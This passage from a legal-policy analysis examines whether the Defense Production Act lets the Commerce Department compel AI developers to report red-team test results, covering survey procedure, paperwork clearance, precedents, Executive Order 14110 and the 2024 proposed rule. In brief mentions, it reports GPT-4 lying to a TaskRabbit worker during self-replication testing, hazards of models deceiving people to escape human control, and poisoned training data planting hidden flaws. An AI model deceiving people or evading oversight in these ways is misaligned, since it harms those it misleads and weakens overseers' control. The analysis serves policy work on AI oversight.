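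Persuasion tests have the weakest connection to national defense. Election interference by a persuasive chatbot is hard to treat as a threat to critical infrastructure because the chatbot influences voters rather than voting machines, even though the Department of Homeland Security designated election systems as critical infrastructure in 2017. The government would have a stronger case for demanding persuasion results if it asked specifically about recruitment by terrorist groups, or about models that the military plans to use in its own information campaigns.

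When the armed forces buy a model, tests for bias and inaccuracy fit the narrow reading of "national defense" better than tests concerning biological weapons do. Commerce was studying parachutes in 2003, and whether a parachute opens is plainly a question about supply. Whether a military translation model misreads one dialect more often than another is a similar question. For consumer products, bias and inaccuracy are the least military subjects, and the same test on a tool for screening job applicants would fall under employment law.

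A questionnaire that covers all five subjects should therefore justify each one separately. Otherwise a company could challenge the whole demand by pointing to its weakest question.

### Developers with no defense contracts

The Act's definition of the "domestic industrial base" covers companies that do not yet work for the government. It includes domestic sources that supply the national defense or "would be reasonably expected to provide" materials or services for it. A company that sells only to consumers may therefore be part of the base.

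A developer without a government contract could argue that it is not a "domestic source," defined as a business that performs substantially all of the work required "under a contract with the United States" in the United States or Canada. Read literally, the definition seems to assume a contract. But if every member of the industrial base already needed one, the reference to companies reasonably expected to provide goods would be almost redundant. Neenan and Nicastro explain that the definition matters because it determines who may receive Title III assistance, and it makes sense for the government to ask where the work will take place before paying for it.

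Section 705 also uses the phrase "United States industrial base" to describe what may be studied, rather than the defined term "domestic industrial base." A court might treat the two as equivalent, since "United States" and "domestic" mean much the same thing here, but the different wording makes it harder to read every detail of the contract language into section 705. Congress defined "defense contractor" separately in the Act and could have used that term if it had wanted to limit the studies to existing suppliers.

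The 2020 ventilator contract with General Motors supports the wider view, because the company could make ventilators even though it was not an established maker of them. A developer of a large general-purpose model is in a similar position, since its product might need little change for military planning or cyber defense, particularly if rival developers already sell comparable models to the Pentagon.

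A company may also be part of the industrial base even if it dislikes military work. Under Title I, the government can compel a company to accept orders, so it might reasonably expect to obtain goods from an unwilling supplier in an emergency. It is less clear whether the government could make an AI developer accept a particular order.

A firm that makes a simple chatbot for ordering pizza is probably still outside the industrial base, even though it sells AI. A foreign developer that does its research abroad is not a domestic source in the usual sense. For the large American developers that Biden's order targeted, however, the lack of a defense contract seems a weak objection. They would do better to challenge the purpose of the questions.

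A President could strengthen the government's position by designating frontier AI as essential to the national defense, which would make it a "critical technology." That would support the claim that its makers matter to defense supply, but it would not make every fact about their products information about supply.

### How far courts have reviewed the finding

No court appears to have published a decision striking down a President's finding that something served the national defense under the DPA. Most litigation has been about money and liability. Neenan and Nicastro cite *Hercules v. United States* (1996), in which manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange wanted the government to cover their costs from injury claims. The Supreme Court refused, but the dispute was over what the government had promised the companies, so the Court did not need to decide whether the herbicide served the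 national defense.

The meat-plant order came closer to being tested in court. Families of Tyson Foods workers who died of COVID-19 sued the company in Iowa state court. Tyson tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that it had kept its plant open at the federal government's direction. In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), a federal appeals court rejected that argument without deciding whether keeping meat plants open was a proper use of the DPA.

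This silence is weak evidence that judges approve of the broad uses. A company that receives a subsidy has no reason to challenge the finding behind it. A company that receives a Title I order gets paid, and Section 707 protects it from liability for complying even if a court later declares the order invalid. An AI developer that must hand over sensitive test records without payment has much more reason to sue.

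A judge would probably separate the meaning of the definition from the facts of the case. Deciding whether "critical infrastructure protection" can include a study of AI models requires interpreting Congress's words, and the end of Chevron deference has changed how much weight courts give the executive's reading. Courts usually defer more to a President on factual judgments about security, such as whether a particular model could damage the power grid.

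The wording of the Act supports this division. In Title I, Congress let the President act on what he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." Section 705's sentence on industry studies does not attach such a phrase to "national defense," although the section elsewhere gives the President discretion over what information to obtain. A judge could defer to a written record that identified a program, a limb and a plausible link to supply. If the government offered only a statement that advanced AI affects national security, the judge would have to work out that link alone and might not find one.

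## How Commerce carries out a mandatory industry survey

A demand for red-team results is easier to defend if it resembles something the Commerce Department already does. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has carried out more than 60 assessments and 150 surveys since 1986, on subjects including rocket propulsion and healthcare products, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions* for companies that received two recent chip surveys. BIS runs them under 15 CFR Part 702, the regulation it adopted in 2015, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs most questionnaires that federal agencies send to the public.

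### From a request to a draft questionnaire

A survey usually begins when another agency asks for one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing with the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists the Defense Department, the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA among the agencies that request studies. According to the filing, many agencies can no longer afford such work and have no legal power to make companies answer. Congress can also order a study, as it did in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which told Commerce to survey the microelectronics industry using Section 705.

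However, Part 702 does not require an outside request. Commerce described its 2024 survey on older-generation chips as a response to its own concern about Chinese overproduction. BIS could therefore start an AI survey on its own, but it would lack a Pentagon letter requesting the study, which would be useful evidence of a defense purpose.

Staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) next define the survey's scope and purpose and work with the requesting agency to choose recipients. BIS explained when it issued the regulation that it picks people likely to have relevant information, including suppliers several transactions away from the finished product. In an AI study, those suppliers could include companies that provide training data. Universities and nonprofits can also receive surveys.

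BIS sends draft questions to government and university experts and to companies in the industry in what it calls a "field test," then revises the form based on their comments. The finished survey is typically a spreadsheet with drop-down menus and check boxes. BIS keeps open-ended questions to a minimum because it finds they take the most time and yield little. Most surveys cover employment, supply chains, finances, production, technical capabilities, research, investment, competition and export controls. BIS usually asks for three years of past data and a one-year forecast, and it sometimes adds a few questions for a particular industry.

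Red-team results would be hard to report in this format. A check box could show whether a developer had tested if its model would help someone develop biological weapons. But officials would learn little from a test score without knowing how many attempts the testers made, which tools the model had and whether its safeguards were on. Drop-down menus also can't capture a transcript. The field test would be especially useful here because developers could tell BIS which records they keep and which they could supply in a comparable form.

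### The ten-person threshold

OMB normally has to clear a survey before BIS sends it. The Paperwork Reduction Act applies when an agency asks ten or more persons, including companies, identical questions, whether answering is voluntary or compulsory. Under OMB's implementing rules, *Controlling Paperwork Burdens on the Public* (eCFR, 1995), the agency counts everyone it asks within any 12-month period.

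Perhaps fewer than ten American companies train the most advanced models, so a drafter might hope to avoid clearance by writing only to them. OMB's rules make this difficult in several ways:

- Separately incorporated subsidiaries and affiliates count toward the ten if the agency can reasonably expect a recipient to pass the questions on to them.
- OMB presumes that a survey involves ten or more persons if the agency addresses it to all or a substantial majority of an industry.
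- A reporting duty in a rule of general applicability automatically counts as involving ten or more, however few companies it affects.

A letter to six leading developers would probably trigger the presumption, because those six could make up most of the frontier AI industry. BIS might reply that the relevant industry is all AI developers, of which six are a small minority, but it would then have to explain why its industry study left out nearly all of them.

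BIS generally doesn't need OMB approval to question a single company, because OMB does not generally treat a request addressed to one person as a request for "information." The term also excludes facts that officials learn through direct observation and answers to unscripted follow-up questions about an approved survey. BIS could therefore get OMB approval for a standard questionnaire and later ask one developer to explain a strange result without asking OMB again.

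### How BIS gets clearance

An agency that wants to collect new information ordinarily takes public comments for 60 days, submits its questions to OMB, and then allows another 30 days for comment. It has to explain why it needs the information, who will probably have to answer, and how many hours they will spend. Those hours include time spent generating the information as well as sending it, so an agency that expected companies to run new tests would have to count the time spent on them.

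OMB also considers whether the information has "practical utility," which depends partly on whether the agency can process and use it in time. This could be a real obstacle to requesting thousands of pages of transcripts. If OMB approves the collection, it issues a control number that the agency must display on the form. The approval can last no more than three years, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the Act.

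The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoids much of this delay through a generic clearance, number 0694-0119, which covers its industrial base surveys as a group. OMB still reviews each survey, but BIS doesn't need a separate authorization every time. In its 2025 renewal notice, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, BIS estimated that 28,000 respondents would spend an average of 11 hours each on the surveys. The first notice drew one comment, which BIS considered unrelated to the surveys.

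It is uncertain whether the generic clearance would cover a demand for red-team results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the clearance partly by saying that its surveys are often similar apart from the industry they study. None of the usual subjects closely matches safety testing; the nearest is "technology and service capabilities." However, BIS lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys it conducted under this clearance, apparently the pilot survey of early 2024.

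The workload could also be a problem, because BIS told OMB to expect each survey to take 8 to 14 hours, and a developer might need much longer to collect and redact its test records. Separate clearance would be safer for a detailed demand, even though it would take months.

### What follows if clearance is missing

A company can use a lack of clearance as a defense. Section 3512 of the Paperwork Reduction Act, reproduced in govinfo's *Public Printing and Documents*, bars the government from penalizing anyone for failing to answer a covered survey that lacks a valid control number. It also bars penalties if the agency failed to tell recipients that they need not answer a survey without one. This is a "complete defense," which a company can raise at any time during the agency's proceedings or in court.

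The main exception is for duties that a statute itself imposes. The eCFR's *Public protection*, OMB's rule on this defense, gives filing a tax return as an example. The exception seems a poor fit for BIS surveys, though the government might argue that it covers them because Part 702 describes answering them as a statutory obligation. A taxpayer has to file a return whether or not the tax authorities send a form, while a company has no duty under Section 705 to give BIS information until BIS asks for it.

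OMB defines a "penalty" to include both fines and equitable relief, such as a court order to do something. The defense might therefore stop a court from ordering a developer to complete the survey, as well as from punishing it for refusing. BIS could respond by obtaining clearance and sending the questions again, so a missing control number would not permanently protect the company's test results.

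### Getting an answer

BIS sends each recipient a personalized letter, a fact sheet, and directions to the online survey. The letter gives the study's purpose, how BIS will protect the answers, and the deadline, which was 30 days for the recent chip surveys.

Part 702, as reproduced on the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industrial Base Surveys* page, lets BIS extend the deadline, generally by no more than two weeks at a time. A company that asks for more time must still meet the original deadline unless BIS grants the extension. BIS may also excuse companies that have no physical presence in the United States, have no connection with the subject, or have been in business for less than a year. The one-year exemption makes more sense for small manufacturers than for AI developers, since a well-funded new AI company might train a powerful model within months. However, BIS can refuse to grant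 the exemption.

Other provisions would have more effect on what an AI developer reports. A private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a recipient from responding, so an outside tester could not withhold results just because its contract with the developer made them secret. BIS also treats a response as inadequate if it gives only aggregate information where the survey asked for specifics. For example, a developer asked for its model's score on each cyberattack task could not report only that the model performed acceptably overall.

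An authorized company official must certify that the answers are complete and correct to the best of their knowledge. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then reviews the response and may return it for correction. In its guidance on the chip surveys, BIS describes such corrections as normal and encourages companies to submit incomplete responses as the deadline approaches so that it has something on record. If a company still won't answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and ask a federal court to enforce it.

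### Analysis and publication

BIS typically finishes its report 12 to 18 months after the formal request. It publishes the data only in aggregate, and respondents can ask for a copy of the public version. BIS may disclose a company's confidential answers only if the Under Secretary who heads the bureau determines that withholding them is contrary to the interest of national defense.

Publishing only aggregate results protects respondents well when 500 manufacturers have answered, but it gives six AI developers less protection, because an informed reader might guess which company produced an unusual result. Aggregation would also make the report less useful. If one model gives substantial help with a pathogen and five do not, an average hides the result that officials most need to know.

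By the time BIS published its report, the developers might have replaced every model in it. Officials would have the confidential individual responses much earlier, so most of an AI survey's value would probably come from those. BIS would also need help evaluating them. Its 2025 cost estimate assumed four employees and at most three assessments at once. Staff who normally analyze supplier lists and balance sheets would have trouble judging the quality of a red-team test. They could consult Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Commerce would have to arrange that before the responses arrived.

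### What four earlier requests asked

Commerce has asked about sensitive matters before, mostly to find out where products come from and whether companies can get enough of them. The table compares four requests by subject.

| Request | Supply | Finances | Security weaknesses | Product performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications, 2011 | Yes, foreign-made equipment and software | Not a reported focus | Yes, including suspicious equipment in networks | No reported demand for test results |
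| Semiconductors, 2021 (voluntary) | Yes, including inventories and delivery times | Yes, sales figures | Not a focus | Not a focus |
| Older-generation chips, 2024 | Yes, including chips made in China | Not the main subject | Only the risk of depending on Chinese supply | Not a focus |
| Additive manufacturing, 2026 | Yes, including raw materials and machine use | Yes, capital spending | Not among the announced subjects | Barriers to proving that parts are fit for use, but no announced demand for test results |

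Bloomberg reported in November 2011 that Commerce had sent the telecommunications survey that April to companies including AT&T and Verizon, though the total number of recipients is unclear. Commerce asked for details of the foreign-made hardware and software in their networks and asked about security incidents, such as the discovery of unauthorized electronic hardware. The government was looking for signs of Chinese spying. BIS keeps individual answers confidential, so it is hard to establish what the government learned.

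This survey is the closest of the four to a demand for red-team results because Commerce asked companies what they had found wrong inside their own systems. A company that had discovered a device copying its traffic would have had to report it. But the survey also concerned the familiar supply question of whether American networks depended on equipment from suppliers the government did not trust. And Commerce asked about weaknesses companies had discovered, rather than the results of deliberate attempts to make a product behave dangerously.

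In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, Commerce published a Federal Register notice asking chipmakers and their customers to voluntarily provide information about products, sales, inventories, delivery times and bottlenecks. Anyone in the supply chain could respond. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she might use compulsory powers, including the DPA, if companies did not cooperate.

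Commerce received more than 150 responses. In January 2022, it reported that chip buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021. But the request was voluntary, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC said it had responded without disclosing customer-specific data. BIS could have rejected that response in a mandatory survey that asked for such data.

A government that wanted red-team results could copy this approach by asking developers to volunteer them and keeping Section 705 in reserve. Asking through an open request for comment in the Federal Register might save time, because OMB's paperwork rules generally don't cover the responses. But developers with reassuring results would have the most reason to answer fully, while those with alarming results might send only a summary, which is a bigger drawback when studying dangers than when studying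 inventories.

For the 2024 survey on older-generation chips, Commerce went back to requiring answers. In its guidance, BIS defined the recipients by role and did not give their number. They included key organizations in sectors important to national security and critical infrastructure that made, assembled or distributed products containing chips, and companies that designed or provided older-generation chips made in China. The government feared that cheap Chinese chips could flood the American market and defeat its efforts to build domestic production.

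In December 2024, Raimondo said the survey had found that two-thirds of American products using chips contained older-generation Chinese ones and that half of companies did not know where their chips came from. BIS had told recipients not to contact their suppliers for missing data, because it wanted to assess what each organization already knew. The form let them mark information as unavailable.

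An AI survey could follow the same practice. If several developers replied that they had never tested for self-replication, officials would learn something important without making anyone run a test. The example also gives developers a good argument that BIS surveys customarily collect existing knowledge. But BIS adopted the practice to reduce the burden on companies and did not present it as a limit on its legal power.

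The additive manufacturing survey, which BIS and the Pentagon launched on November 16, 2026, comes closest to asking about product testing. Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) explains that manufacturers who want to supply 3D-printed parts to the military may have to qualify the raw material, the machine, the software and the finished part's shape. Qualification can take years, and the cost falls most heavily on small businesses and new suppliers. The government plans to use the answers from about 500 entities to set common qualification standards, shape procurement policy and direct investment. The survey has no published outcome yet.

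Here Commerce treats the cost and length of testing as part of industrial capacity. An AI survey could do the same by asking developers how long red-team tests take, how many qualified testers they can hire, and whether slow testing or a shortage of testers delays sales to the military. Those questions would be much closer to precedent than asking what the tests found.

Companies in the two industries might also differ in how willingly they answer. The trade-press article *The Pentagon and Commerce Department Solicit AM Data Nationwide* predicts that manufacturers will cooperate, though some nervously, because refusing would be bad business for firms that depend on the Pentagon. An AI developer that earns most of its money from consumers and private companies has less to lose by refusing.

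### How far the precedents support an AI survey

These four requests show that Commerce has repeatedly sought confidential information from commercial companies about products with both civilian and military uses. They are also precedent for asking about security weaknesses, at least when the government connects those weaknesses to supply. As far as public descriptions show, none required a company to hand over the results of safety tests on its own product.

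In September 2024, Commerce proposed regular AI reporting that would include the outcomes of red-team tests. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) quotes the bureau's head, Alan Estevez, as saying that the proposal would build on a long history of surveys that informed the government about "emerging risks" in important industries. Estevez had a fair point about the surveys of telecommunications and Chinese chips, but "risk" there mostly meant reliance on a foreign supplier. A model that helps an amateur make a weapon poses a different kind of risk, and the four requests offer little direct support for treating the two alike.

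### Whether a recurring duty has a precedent

The precedent is even weaker for making developers report repeatedly. BIS described its recent chip surveys as one-time collections, though it acknowledged that it had done similar assessments before and might do so again. Repeated surveys differ from a standing duty to report because BIS must check each new survey's purpose and the existing data before it begins, while a standing duty continues until the government changes the rule.

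The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have added such a duty to Part 702. The bureau traced the duty to President Biden's instruction that companies provide information "on an ongoing basis."

Another BIS regulation, 15 CFR Part 701, requires American companies to report each year on certain offset agreements with foreign buyers of defense goods. This shows that annual reporting is compatible with the DPA. But the offset reports concern defense sales, and BIS collects them for a report that Congress specifically ordered. The 2024 proposal for regular reports on AI safety tests relied instead on an executive order and the general language of Section 705.

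## Drafting the demand: the 2023 order and the 2024 proposed rule

Anyone drafting a new demand for red-team results can start from two texts. Section 4.2 of President Biden's order set out what the Commerce Department had to collect from AI developers. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule for collecting that information every quarter.

### Whom the order covered

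Section 4.2(a) of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. It also required reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, a set of linked machines powerful enough to train such a model.

The order did not explain how a company demonstrates intent. A signed contract for thousands of chips would presumably count, but a remark to investors might not. The duty to report on models applied only to "companies," while the duty to report clusters also covered individuals and other organizations. A university that trained a large model on rented machines could have argued that neither duty applied to it.

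Owners of clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Officials could also use that information to check the developers' reports, for example by questioning a company that owned an enormous cluster but claimed to have no training plans.

### What developers had to report

The order required developers to provide "information, reports, or records" on three subjects. The quoted phrase closely follows the wording of Section 705.

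The first requirement covered training. Developers had to describe current and planned work on dual-use models, including how they protected the training process from "sophisticated threats." An intruder who altered the training data could give a model a hidden flaw that later tests might miss.

Developers also had to identify who owned the model's weights and who possessed them. These may be different companies if a cloud provider stores the files. Developers had to describe the physical and digital security protecting the weights, since anyone who steals the weights has the model.

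The clause on red-team results was more complicated. It covered a model's performance in "relevant" tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of Commerce. Developers also had to describe what they had done to improve the results. But the order gave NIST 270 days to write its guidance, and Commerce had to start collecting reports in 90. Until the guidance was ready, developers had to report any tests they had conducted on four hazards:

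- making it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons;
- discovering software vulnerabilities and developing ways to exploit them;
- using software or tools "to influence real or virtual events";
- self-replication or propagation.

This list is narrower than the order's definition of a dual-use model, which also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and the use of deception to escape human control. The list would have covered the GPT-4 test in which the model lied to a TaskRabbit worker, because the testers were studying self-replication, but it might not have covered a test of lying alone.

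The description of the third hazard is unclear. It most naturally refers to a model that acts through other programs, such as by making trades or operating machinery, but an official could stretch it to cover online propaganda. A new demand should specify the behavior it covers.

The order also left Commerce to decide which records counted as "results," so developers could not be sure what to keep. (Whether the clause could oblige a developer to run a new test is a separate question.)

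### The pilot survey of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first AI survey on January 26, 2024, two days before the 90-day deadline. The proposed rule's Federal Register notice (2024) describes the survey as mandatory for companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use models. BIS later called the survey a pilot.

BIS did not name the recipients or say how many there were in either announcement. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, describes the respondents only as major AI developers and providers of computing power. News coverage mentioned OpenAI, Google and Amazon as companies whose projects the government would learn about, but that does not prove that each received the survey. The obvious place to look for the questionnaire is the online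 White House database to which BIS directs readers for background materials from its past surveys.

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo gives the best public account of the questions. In Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and other tech giants will have to warn US government*, she describes a survey requiring companies to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and to share the safety data. Taken literally, that is broader than the order, which covered only models above a high threshold.

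The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced the new duty three days after the survey began. Evidence that companies had responded came months later, when the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that they had notified the department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters.

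This is good evidence that the demand produced some test results, though Commerce was publicizing its own achievements and gave no details of what the tests had found. But in September 2024, BIS wrote that the order's computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use," so the results companies sent in probably concerned models below it. BIS may have asked for those results because the companies were planning larger models, or the companies may have volunteered them.

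### How the proposed rule changed the thresholds

In Section 4.2(b), Biden told Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. The order set temporary conditions to apply until Commerce did so. BIS proposed to replace them in a new section of its survey regulations, 15 CFR 702.7.

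| Subject | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports on models | "Companies" | Any "covered U.S. person," including individuals and universities |
| General models | More than 10^26 operations to train the model | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster | A single datacenter | No such limit |
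| Network speed within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Maximum power of a cluster | 10^20 operations a second | More than 10^20 operations a second, "without sparsity" |
| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. "Sparsity" is a technique that lets chips skip some calculations. Chipmakers often advertise a higher speed that assumes sparsity, so excluding it keeps the figures comparable.

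BIS would have dropped the requirement that a cluster be in a single datacenter, so the rule would have covered machines spread over several buildings. The higher network speed threshold would have excluded some clusters with slower networks. BIS would also have extended the duty to entities organized under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. A foreign company that trained its models abroad would generally have remained outside the rule, even if Americans used them.

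A less noticeable change could have created a loophole. The order counted all the operations used to train a *model*, while the proposed rule counted those in a *training run*. Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations for a model's initial training and another 4 × 10^25 to refine it. Together the two stages exceed the threshold, but neither does alone. BIS defined a training run broadly enough that it could have treated both stages as one run, but a drafter could avoid that dispute by counting all the operations used to train the finished model.

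### What BIS would have asked

In its notice, BIS connected the demand to defense supply more carefully than the order had. It argued that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already used AI models and would need more advanced ones to stay competitive. The government therefore needed to know, BIS said, how many American companies could build such models and whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defense products. It also wanted to know what dangerous abilities developers had found, so that the government could decide whether to pay for countermeasures.

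The proposed questions covered the order's three subjects and added a fourth, "other information" about the safety and reliability of dual-use models, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. BIS attributed this fourth subject to Section 4.2(a)(i), but the order does not include it. BIS could still have relied on Section 705 to ask, but an open-ended question fits poorly with a statute that requires an official to define the scope of an inquiry before it begins.

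BIS also repeated the four interim hazards in its explanation, but it left them and the reference to NIST's guidance out of the proposed regulation, which called only for results of "relevant AI red-team testing." Developers would therefore have had to wait for BIS's questions to learn which tests counted.

### The quarterly timetable

The rule would have worked as follows:

1. By January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 each year, a developer or cluster owner would email BIS a notice of any covered activity planned for the next six months. BIS also expected to hear about activity during the quarter just ended.
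2. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the recipient would have 30 calendar days to answer.
3. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, the recipient would have 14 days to correct it.
4. If BIS needed an answer clarified, the recipient would have seven days to respond but could ask for longer.

After reporting a covered activity, a company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm that fact for seven more quarters.

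This timetable would have given officials early notice of training but not necessarily of test results. A developer planning to begin training in September would tell BIS by April 15, and BIS might have answers about security by the end of May. If the developer finished training in December, tested the model in January and released it on February 10, its next notice would be due on January 15. BIS might send questions on February 1, and the developer could wait until March 3 to answer, so officials might not see the test results until three weeks after the model's release.

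Ben Buchanan had said that the government wanted to know models were safe before their release, but the proposed rule would not have guaranteed that. A drafter with the same aim should set a deadline before release, such as 30 days, and also require the developer to report any important later results.

BIS estimated that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, and thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter; with five, each would spend 1,000 hours a year. Either annual figure is small for a company that can afford to train such a model, but much larger than the 8 to 14 hours BIS expects for an ordinary industrial base survey.

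### How much computing the threshold represents

The threshold for models and the threshold for clusters fit together. A model that needs 10^26 operations, trained on a cluster that performs 10^20 a second, takes 10^6 seconds:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

That assumes every chip works at its theoretical maximum. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. At 40 percent of the maximum, a realistic rate for a large run, training takes about 29 days. A company could start and finish a covered run between two quarterly notices, so BIS needed to ask about plans.

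OpenAI and xAI have not fully disclosed how much computing went into their main models, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26.

| Model | Estimated operations | Compared with the threshold | Time on a 10^20 cluster at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | About one-fifth | 6 days |
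| A model at the threshold | 10^26 | Equal | 29 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | About five times | 145 days |

Even if the estimate for GPT-4 were too low by a factor of four, the model would still fall below the threshold. The estimate for Grok 4 is above the threshold by a similar margin. The threshold covered almost no models in use in 2024, but within a year it had begun to cover leading ones.

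The cluster threshold is harder to apply because a chip's speed depends on the precision of the numbers it handles, and BIS did not specify which precision to use. Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip when BIS proposed the rule, performs about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with less precise 8-bit numbers. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size xAI announced in September 2024, therefore falls just short of 10^20 with 16-bit numbers but reaches nearly 2 × 10^20 with 8-bit numbers.

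### Objections to the design

BIS specifically asked for comments on the thresholds, the quarterly schedule, and the collection and storage of the data, with a deadline of October 11, 2024. Some commenters opposed the proposed rule entirely, including Americans for Prosperity (2024), which wanted BIS to withdraw it as an abuse of the DPA. Others suggested changes. Agencies normally respond to comments in the final rule, but BIS never issued one, so any reply to the comments has to come from the proposal itself or from the merits of the objections.

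The software industry association SIIA (2024) said that developers calculate computing power in different ways and asked for a consistent baseline. BIS had partly dealt with this in a note that counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the operations used in training is to multiply the model's parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. For a model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens, this gives 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A developer that counted each such pair as one operation would get half that number and conclude that it had nothing to report.

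The note left other questions open. For example, developers often use a large model to generate training material for a smaller one, and BIS did not explain whether the computation used to generate that material counts toward the smaller model's total.

A more basic objection is that computing power is a poor proxy for danger. V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4, yet V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on standard tests. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss more models that can do dangerous things.

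In BIS's defense, it can apply a computing-power threshold before anyone can test the model, and the order required Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. That defense is reasonable if Commerce does update them, though raising a threshold to spare small companies would also exempt more capable models from reporting. A better design might use computing power to decide who must give notice of training, and then require reports on any smaller model whose tests reveal a serious hazard.

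BIS argued that quarterly reports would give the government timely information while letting companies plan ahead. But under that schedule, a dangerous discovery on April 16 might not reach BIS for three months. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked BIS to create a voluntary way for company staff and third parties to report. Their reports could reveal urgent problems sooner and might expose a company that left something out of its quarterly report. BIS would need a way to verify the voluntary reports, however, and some employees would need protection from retaliation.

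BIS called the data "extremely sensitive." Its files would have shown which companies planned to train large models, how they protected the weights and which tests had revealed dangerous abilities, all of which would interest a spy. BIS said in advance that Section 705 and its own regulations would keep the information confidential, but those rules only restrict what officials may disclose and don't protect against hacking. BIS's plan to collect the first notices by email also gave reason to doubt that the data would be secure.

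SIIA also wanted BIS to limit its questions to information critical to national security, partly so that the bureau could process the answers. Collecting less would also reduce the harm from a breach. For the most hazardous material, such as a transcript with working instructions for a weapon, BIS could leave the record with the developer and send cleared officials to read it, since Section 705 allows inspection. But officials could not then easily compare different companies' transcripts.

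### The revocation and the unfinished rule

Three days after revoking Biden's order in January 2025, Trump told agencies to review what they had done under it. In February 2026, a tracking database still listed the Bureau of Industry and Security's rule as proposed, with no final version. The rule could still have been formally withdrawn, since such databases can miss withdrawals.

A later administration could not finish the rule as BIS wrote it, because BIS had relied on Biden's order for the duty to report and for most of the questions. BIS had also cited the DPA and the Obama administration's 2012 delegation, which both remain in force and could support a new version. After two years of rapid change in AI, BIS would be wise to propose the rule again and take new comments on the thresholds.

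Section 705 itself restricts disclosure of the answers that companies had already given BIS, so those answers remained legally protected after the order that prompted their collection was revoked.

### Voluntary reviews in 2026

The government now gets some information about new models through voluntary arrangements. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that by the August 1 deadline, officials had finished the framework for pre-release reviews under Trump's June 2026 order, but the White House would not disclose what it contained or when companies would use it.

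According to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*, officials briefed a handful of companies and told them the framework would stay private. Some in the industry worried that other developers would not volunteer for a process they knew little about. Biden's demand was compulsory, but its terms were public.

There is also some dispute over how voluntary the reviews are. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit seeking the government's records, alleges that officials have been deciding which models companies may release, when and to whom. It also alleges that in June Commerce gave a leading developer 90 minutes to comply with a directive. The group's earlier *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) asked Commerce for the framework and the names of the participating companies. If officials are giving orders, they need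 a legal basis, and a company that receives an order should ask whether it rests on the DPA.

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to another set of voluntary measures, centered on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies also promised to embed outside experts in their development work, Sanger (2026) reports in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*. These experts could learn far more than a quarterly questionnaire would reveal, but the government benefits only if they or the companies share what they find. Buchanan told Sanger that the Biden administration followed voluntary pledges with an order because it recognized in 2023 that pledges would not be enough.

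Commerce's own testing center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is another source of results. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. If test results pass through informal channels, BIS will find it harder to check what other agencies already hold before it sends a survey.

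## Judging the purpose: industry study or regulation

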